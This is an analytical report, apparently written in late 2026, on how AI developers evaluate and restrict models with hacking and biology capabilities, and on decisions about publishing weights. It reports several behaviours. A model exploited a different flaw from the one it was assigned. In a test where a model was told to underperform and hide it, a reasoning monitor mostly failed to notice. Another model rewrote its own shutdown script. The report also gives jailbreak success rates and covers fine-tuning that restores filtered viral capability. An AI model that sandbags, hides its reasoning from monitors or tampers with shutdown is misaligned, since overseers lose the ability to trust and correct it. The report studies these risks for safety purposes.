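On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to write working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's engine for running web-page code. The scoring is generous, since a model gets five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt gives it complete control. Astra may also have remembered some of the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and broke in through that one.

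To get around this, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Expert-led tests came closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's security staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack against a build that lacked some of the public version's protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the public version. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and took complete control within 12 hours.

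The outside lab Irregular got less alarming results. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. Astra did solve 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published evidence of complete success covers only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to generalise from those two when it rated Astra Critical. That seems reasonable for a company that treats its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. But it was a judgment, and a company in more of a hurry could have read Irregular's results as grounds for a lower rating.

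### Why OpenAI judged Astra safe to release

Two days after the Critical finding, OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. The evidence of danger had grown since 7 August, so only the safeguards could justify the release, as with Fable 5.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated attackers had written the requests to get past earlier OpenAI models, which makes the older model's low score unsurprising. Half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the gain probably reflects more than training against familiar attacks.

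The remaining 8.5% would be worrying if refusals were the only defence. If an attacker tried ten such prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. OpenAI measured the model alone, but the public product also has filters that check conversations, and staff and software that look for suspicious accounts.

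Tests of the whole system went better. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. The firms could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI's own automated searches, however, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company added defences against them and kept testing.

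After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative. It gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, unauthorised target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the planted target in more than half of the tests, but Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that a test with two planted targets provides little evidence about other situations.

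However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Astra can control what it writes there much better than its predecessor could. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation and hide it, a monitor that read only this reasoning usually missed the deception. OpenAI concedes in the system card that it would probably not catch such concealment reliably.

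This does not undermine Astra's Critical rating, because hiding ability would only lower a model's score. It is a larger problem for the next model that OpenAI rates below a threshold.

### What the public and the vetted users get

OpenAI split access to Astra much as Anthropic had split access to its model. At launch, the public version allowed defensive work such as secure code review but blocked exploit writing, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Vetted defenders can apply for a setting called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use demonstration exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, the public version completed 2.4% of requests to write one, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader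 set of advanced hacking requests.

At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber features. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, Forlini (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations. Anthropic had named its launch partners. Without the names, outsiders cannot judge whether the testers who got early access were those with the most important software to protect.

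OpenAI acknowledged in a briefing that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Hugging Face had already run into this problem. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused when Hugging Face tried to use them against the July attack, and it turned to an openly available Chinese model. A restriction meant to favour defenders can leave them worse equipped than the attacker if they are not on the approved list when the attack happens.

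### Whether the restriction gave defenders time

A head start is useful only if defenders fix flaws before attackers gain the same ability. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May contains the best data on how quickly they did. Its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws (those of high or critical severity) in their own software. The report gives no total for how many of these they had fixed. It has fuller figures for Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

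| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and serious, among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 reports include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them directly.)

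The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. People confirmed only 62% of the checked flaws as serious. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported a better result from a smaller sample, with reviewers agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases.

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a lower figure of 6%, or 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. Schneier found the shortage of patches suspicious, but Anthropic says that many reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed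 flaws.

Companies that own their code moved faster. Besides Mozilla's 271 fixes, the security firm Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Businesses also used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is many more than the 75 patches in the table, though the two figures cover different software and degrees of severity. For much of this work, staff who could write and install fixes seem to have mattered more than exclusive access to the strongest model.

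Publishing a patch also creates a danger, because attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes, and Mythos Preview could turn such known flaws into exploits. Users who have not yet installed the update are then more exposed than before. A head start therefore has to last until users update, which can be long after the maintainer finishes the patch.

Davies reports that the head of Anthropic's red team, which studies dangerous abilities, predicted in April that rivals would need six to 18 months to release similar models. In June the company expected many developers to do so within six to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra just under five months after the Mythos Preview announcement. The two companies' models are hard to compare exactly, but Mythos Preview had led on ExploitBench in May, and Astra's full score in September, even if memory inflated it, suggests that OpenAI had caught up or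 come close. One early rival does not refute a forecast about many companies, but it does show that a leading developer can count on little time before a competitor releases a similar model.

OpenAI released Astra with safeguards, so its release did not give every attacker the same ability, but the release of an equally capable open-weight model would. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimated that open-weight models were only several months behind the best closed ones, so defenders should expect the head start that began in April 2026 to run out within months.

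Anthropic ended the period of strict restriction before defenders had caught up. Fable 5 went on sale 63 days after the launch of Glasswing. The software industry's convention is to give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so even a flaw that Anthropic reported on launch day could still have been unpatched without anyone missing a deadline. Anthropic based the release on its confidence in the classifiers and set no target for the number of repairs. If the classifiers fail, defenders will lose their head start, because attackers will gain the model's full ability while many of the flaws are still unpatched.

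On this evidence, the restriction gave defenders time, and large companies with security staff used it well. Open-source projects benefited much less because they were short of people. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion. In its 2 June post, it promised to shift support from finding flaws to fixing them, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools, compared with the about 200 members Glasswing had at the time.

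### Access at the end of 2026

At the end of the year, both product lines were still split into a public version and one for vetted users. A US government order interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic later restored it. By late November the newest pair was Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again shared a single underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing partners paid in April. Security teams no longer need an invitation and can apply through a Cyber Verification Program. The pause of 30 November applies to new models.

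Anthropic widened access to the models even as it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It made the change in its report on the Mythos 5.1 generation, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The public can use OpenAI's Astra with its safeguards on, and Daybreak remains the route to its stronger defensive functions. In late September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High for hacking, one level below Astra. Anthropic's November comparison also includes GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on a test of long simulated attacks. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but each company used its own set of tasks, so the scores may not be comparable.

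Anthropic's scores for its own models are easier to compare. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on that test, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a small set of vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 also scored higher on rediscovering known flaws, at 81.3% to 78.3%. Yet customers need vetting only to use Opus 5.5's advanced hacking functions. Anthropic now restricts only some functions at a level of ability that once led it to restrict a whole model, and how much protection this gives depends on how well the safeguards work.

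## How developers decide whether to publish model weights

Anthropic and OpenAI could sell models with dangerous hacking skills to the public because they kept the weights. A developer that publishes weights gives up safeguards that run on its own servers, like those used for Fable 5 and Astra, and misusers can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer therefore has to judge how dangerous the model could be after misusers alter it, and allow for what they may learn to do later.

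A test by the safety organisation Concordia AI suggests how much the filters on a developer's servers can reduce unsafe behaviour. Concordia checked whether a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

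### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers of other open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and their OpenAI colleagues (2025) objected that determined attackers would not use that version. They tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and then measured the result. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

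The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The last assumption matters because a group that could build its own model would gain little from OpenAI's.

The study covered biology and hacking. It left out self-improvement, the third hazard in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to the High level in that area and further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

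Some further training was enough to make the model refuse almost no unsafe requests, and it did about as well as before on general tests. The researchers then tried to add skill by training one version to answer biology questions with a web browser and another to solve security puzzles with hacking tools. The table compares the altered models with o3, a leading OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

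| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Questions on the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting 52 unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
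| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

In biology, part of the gain came from removing the refusals. The released model scored zero on the questions about making a biological threat because it refused to answer them, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On finding errors in lab procedures, the altered model fell short of the expert baseline of 54%, even after training aimed at that skill. These are written tests, and most consist of harmless questions about skills an attacker would also need, so a high score does not show that a novice could do the laboratory work.

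Fine-tuning barely improved the model's performance at hacking. The released model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It ignored the browser in 74% of attempts and found useful information with it in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

An attacker can also have the model try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer might accept that, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

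### OpenAI's argument for release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that informed the decision to publish the models' weights. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to OpenAI's High capability level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not, even with the company's own training methods. The second was whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests.

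The first answer is weaker for biology than for hacking. The altered model matched o3 on the external biology tests, and o3 was below High, but the study does not report how far below. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Testing gpt-oss against that model would have given a better idea of the remaining margin, but the study did not do this.

The second answer rests on a comparison with other open models that the researchers did not fine-tune, and those models might have scored higher with fine-tuning. The marginal risk of gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest, but the models already in circulation were also more dangerous than the study could show.

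Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did:

- Their training material was small and patchy. It included many puzzles about codes and ciphers, for example, but no real zero-day flaws.
- They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had obtained better results by dividing an attack among several cooperating AI agents.
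- They did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on about half the usual amount of several biology-related datasets. To see what difference this made, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut. The two did about equally well in biology. The researchers took this as a sign that an attacker could not gain much quickly by putting the data back. It also means the cut had not made gpt-oss noticeably safer.

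The study is still a better basis for publishing weights than a refusal rate, because it comes closer to measuring the capability an attacker would have. If fine-tuning brought a later model to High, OpenAI would need safeguards that still work after the weights are published, and it has few of those. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and warned that a series of small steps could take open models there.

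### Meta's retreat from open weights

Meta was the largest American company to argue for open weights on principle. In a July 2024 open letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike its rivals, did not make money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

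Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. The public could use the model through Meta's app and website, and selected partners got a private preview of the API. Fortune (2026) called this more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta presented the change as temporary and said it hoped to open-source future versions. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) also reported a plan to release a version of Muse Spark under an open-source licence.

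Meta published its safety report on the model 20 days after the launch. The High finding for chemistry and biology did not by itself rule out publishing the weights. But Meta's chosen safeguards were refusals, detection of persistent misusers and long-term monitoring of suspicious behaviour, and only the refusals would come with the weights. So Meta cleared the model for use "within Meta AI", its own assistant.

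The refusals were not especially robust either. Automated attackers that adapted their requests over several turns got forbidden content out of Muse Spark in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These attackers used only prompts, whereas someone with the weights could retrain the model.

Meta had much less cause for concern about hacking. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, while Opus 4.6 solved about 93%. Muse Spark also completed none of ten longer attack scenarios.

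Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on their ability to help people overcome obstacles to making or using a chemical or biological weapon. A higher score means greater ability.

| Obstacles tested | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
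| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Anyone could already download a model that did slightly better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on carrying out an operation. Under OpenAI's second question, publishing Muse Spark would have added little in biology, though perhaps something in chemistry. Meta's thresholds depend mainly on what the model itself can contribute to a catastrophe, so Muse Spark still rated High even though the other model was available.

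Meta still publishes some model weights. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer and said it planned to do the same for its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. Under its framework, Meta would have to show that Muse Spark 1.2 posed no more than moderate risk without the safeguards on Meta's servers. It could do this by removing some of the model's knowledge or by finding that the April rating had been too cautious.

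A developer whose model is behind a competitor's has a weaker argument for publishing its weights if the competitor's model is hosted behind safeguards than if it is open. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 was behind the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding test, but those models are hosted behind safeguards.

### How Moonshot and Z.AI timed their releases

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Kimi K3 had just beaten every rival, including closed models, on a leaderboard where developers compared the models' web-page code without knowing which model had written it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still let a company release the weights of such a capable model.

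Chinese developers have government support to consider as well as their own view of the risks. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that this support has contributed substantially to the spread of Chinese open models, although it is not the only cause and may not last.

Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent registration requirements.

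OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that the model was not dangerous enough to withhold, even after malicious fine-tuning. A developer that delays publishing its model's weights instead accepts that the model may be dangerous and relies on defenders to fix software flaws in the meantime. The model is no safer after the delay, so the case for publishing depends on how many flaws defenders have fixed by then. The slow patching of open-source software after Project Glasswing suggests that a few weeks would not be enough for many projects.

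GLM-5.3 also shows a limit of tests like OpenAI's. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reports that Z.AI built it on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and greatly expanded the later stages of training. The company was hoping to improve coding and cybersecurity skills without a larger base model. Wallace and colleagues had found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but they added only a modest amount to a model that was already extensively trained. A developer with more computing power or better methods can evidently improve the same model further. Few criminals have Z.AI's resources, but training methods spread and become cheaper, while published weights remain available. A malicious fine-tuning test therefore estimates what is possible when the test is run, and that estimate may become too low.

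Other companies are trying to make the weights themselves less dangerous. Alibaba and Tencent have said that they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing them, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha. If the reduction lasted, it would protect better than training a model to refuse, because a misuser would have to teach the model the skill instead of merely unlocking it. But it is difficult to reduce hacking ability without also reducing the general coding skill that customers want, because the two grow together, as they did in Mythos Preview.

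### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. It expected similar abilities to reach less careful actors before long and said the fallout "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos if such a model got out.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the release of GLM-5.3 had tested these warnings. He thought the model had reached the level of Mythos Preview "by all measures". Anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had come out in April. He expected that this would have led to more security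 incidents and accelerated existing trends, but not caused a sudden jump in risk.

Within weeks, researchers disclosed many critical flaws in widely used software, in what some people called "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but was nervous about it, stressed that he was not a security expert, and conceded that "fine" might not have been the right word. He now expected an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software. He still thought that the talk of disaster had been exaggerated and misled the US government.

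Lambert discusses an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws and combine them into attacks. Epoch built a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, even if the user clicked nothing. Anthropic's clearest evidence about Mythos Preview had also come from Firefox exploits, so Epoch's result supports the view that an open model had reached the same kind of ability. Lambert correctly notes that an exploit is only one step, because the attacker still has to bring victims to the page, but criminals already do that routinely, and writing the exploit used to be the part that required rare skill.

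Black October is weak evidence for either side. A disclosure usually means someone found a flaw and reported it, so a surge in disclosures may reflect defenders' work. Lambert interpreted the reported strain on emergency security teams this way. The number of disclosures also does not show whether open models, closed models or people found the flaws. Skilled attackers also try to avoid notice, as OpenAI recognised when it looked for misuse of GPT-2.

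One weakness in Lambert's claim about April is that the members of Project Glasswing had been finding and fixing flaws in their software for months by the time Z.AI published its weights. If the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers would have faced software that nobody had yet searched with a model of that strength. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what an open release would have done in April, and could even be a sign that the restriction worked.

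However, the people who predicted disaster did not say that a few months' head start would prevent it. Most of the serious flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source projects were still unpatched in late May, and volunteers are unlikely to have fixed all of them over the summer. If access to a model of this class were enough to cause a catastrophe, some sign of it should have appeared by the end of October. The evidence so far fits Lambert's revised view of serious and costly disruption better than either "fine" or "disaster".

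### How far open models are behind

Because marginal risk depends on what is already available, estimates of the gap between open and closed models have become part of the argument about publishing weights. GLM-5.3 allows a rough check, for hacking, of the Singapore Consensus's estimate of several months, if Lambert is right that it matched Mythos Preview. The length of the gap then depends on where one starts counting:

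| Starting point in 2026 | Days until Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August |
|---|---|
| Anthropic begins using Mythos Preview internally, 24 February | 171 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | 129 |
| Anthropic puts Fable 5 on general sale, 9 June | 66 |

The gap was longer for the weights themselves because Z.AI initially withheld them. Z.AI still took less than the six to 12 months that Anthropic had forecast in June for many developers.

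Judging by the first two intervals, a company like Anthropic can delay the spread of new hacking abilities by about four to six months if it withholds a model that has them. That is long enough to patch a typical serious flaw, but probably too short to patch thousands.

For a company like Z.AI, the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on how much more the model helps criminals than the best one they can already use without safeguards. None of the three intervals measures this. For a criminal who could not get past the classifiers on Fable 5 or the vetting for Mythos 5, the best alternative to GLM-5.3 was probably another open model or a jailbroken hosted one. That criminal gained much more from GLM-5.3 than its lag behind Anthropic's models would suggest.

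OpenAI's use of o3 as a baseline in 2025 has the same problem. Wallace and colleagues tested a version of o3 that almost never refused biology questions, which they called an upper bound on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public model or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. As safeguards on hosted models improve, an attacker can get less from them, so an equally capable open model adds more to what the attacker can do.

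An average gap also hides differences between skills. In July, the open model Kimi K3 led all its rivals at one kind of coding, although open models were generally behind. An open model could similarly lead in one dangerous skill even if its overall score were unremarkable.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek has made the gap a formal criterion. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which sets out when the company may withhold weights. According to 观察者网, the file was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, so it is unclear whether the policy stands in this form.

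DeepSeek reaffirms that it will keep publishing weights, citing benefits for research, outside scrutiny and data privacy. But it approves hosted access and open-weight release separately, so it may consider a model safe enough for its app but not for download. Before publishing any weights, it will test the model without the filters that protect the hosted service.

The tests cover four hazard domains: cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people, and loss of control. In each, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections make the risk acceptable. The model's tendencies matter most for loss of control, where DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

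DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, and assigns it a tier in each domain. It does not base these tiers on the model's general ranking, since a model that is mediocre overall might still be among the best at one dangerous skill.

| Tier | Ability in the domain | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
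| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, protections that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

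A red line is a level of danger that a developer should never cross. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines each line by where people use the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables that actor to do. An L3 model may be published only if the risk remaining after all protections is clearly below the red line.

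The policy improves on a simple marginal-risk argument because L2 and L3 models have to pass an absolute test as well as a relative one. The test at L1 is mainly relative, so risk could still creep up with each release. If a rival published a model that could break into well-defended networks, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model that would have been L2 or L3 the day before would now be L1, although it could do the same damage. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools of about 2021.

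*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's assessors must record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to a risk, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of the harm. DeepSeek also promises not to release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. Both measures would help if assessors took them seriously, but neither requires a full red-line analysis of an L1 model.

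DeepSeek compares its models with leading closed models available through an API, so whether a model counts as L3 can depend on which scores DeepSeek uses for the closed models. On hacking tests, the public version of a closed model may score close to zero because its safeguards block the test, while the version for vetted users scores very high. Almost any competent open model would count as L3 if DeepSeek used the public version, but a model with formidable hacking skills could be placed in L2 if it used the best published scores.

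DeepSeek leaves the size of the safety margin to expert judgment and gives no number for it. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models. It does promise to state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish. It also promises to keep the staff who test models independent of those who release them. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal and product. It can invite outside experts, but DeepSeek's own people decide whether the margin is wide enough.

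## Biology models: withheld data, vetted users and delayed code

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on biology because a general-purpose model might help a novice carry out known laboratory methods. The worry about biology models, which are trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein data, is that an expert might use one to design something that does not exist in nature. Some developers have left dangerous sequences out of the training data before publishing the weights. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website, and OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind only to organisations it has vetted.

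### What a biology model does

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as GPT-2 predicted English text. It was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. A model trained this way can estimate whether a mutation will damage an organism, because sequences that work tend to resemble those that have survived evolution. It can also write new sequences.

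Protein models do something similar with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules and how they fit together. Chemists can use it to look for drugs that bind to a chosen protein.

A model that predicts the effects of mutations could help a vaccine designer anticipate how a virus will change, or help an attacker choose which mutations to make. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, says that biosecurity specialists have usually distinguished chatbots, which "raise the floor" by giving novices access to existing knowledge, from biology models, which "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design worse pathogens. The difference affects which safeguards are useful. A chatbot's safeguards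 have to stop large numbers of unskilled people, while the most worrying user of a biology model is a trained scientist, who is also more likely to be able to alter published weights.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that AI agents can choose, run and combine biology tools. This could let novices do work that used to require an expert, and let experts test many more designs. The brief adds that agents may bypass or disable safeguards built into individual tools.

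It is unclear how much danger any of this adds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on chatbots and biology tools and found it to be at an early stage and often speculative. A design made on a computer also has to be produced and tested before anyone knows whether it works. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) notes that errors compound across the steps of a biological project, so one unreliable step can hold back the whole effort.

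### Leaving dangerous data out of training

The Arc Institute introduced Evo 2 in February 2025 and published the weights of versions with 1 billion, 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. It had excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. The developers did not want the shared model to spread the ability "to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses", according to their own paper, as quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA, which helped to develop the model, lists this exclusion as the only entry under "Safety" in a short comparison of Evo 2 with its predecessor.

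EvolutionaryScale made a similar choice for ESM3-open, the downloadable version of its protein model ESM3. It removed from the training data sequences unique to viruses and sequences from the Select Agents and Toxins List, the US government's register of dangerous pathogens and poisons. Its stated aim was "to reduce the capability of ESM3-open on these sequences". It also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

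Data exclusion appeals to developers who want to publish weights because it doesn't rely on a filter that a misuser could switch off. But Black and colleagues point out that a model trained on little virus data is less useful for designing vaccines, work that is most urgent during an epidemic.

### How easily fine-tuning restores the ability

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it on the sequences that its developer left out, and most of the relevant data is public. The most informative test of whether exclusion still works after such fine-tuning comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Earlier tests of Evo 2 had no such comparison because there was no unfiltered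 version.

One task was to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. The researchers scored each model's ranking against laboratory results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. In the largest models, leaving out viral data lowered the score on viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed the score on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest models to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 without the viral data. The score on other proteins rose by about 0.23 either way.

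Most of the average loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and the tests found almost no loss for some other families. Filtering can cause little loss for a family that the unfiltered model already handles poorly.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, and average performance returned to the level of the unfiltered models. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end AI chip and cost $47 to $79. Every model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens of further training, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, and the tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

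Two teams fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 in 2025. Black and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses and, for comparison, another on viruses that infect only bacteria. Wei, Che and colleagues ran a broader set of tests in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025).

| Test of Evo 2 | Study | As published | After fine-tuning on human viruses | For comparison |
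|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next letter in 12 unseen viruses (lower is better) | Black and colleagues | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 after fine-tuning on viruses of bacteria |
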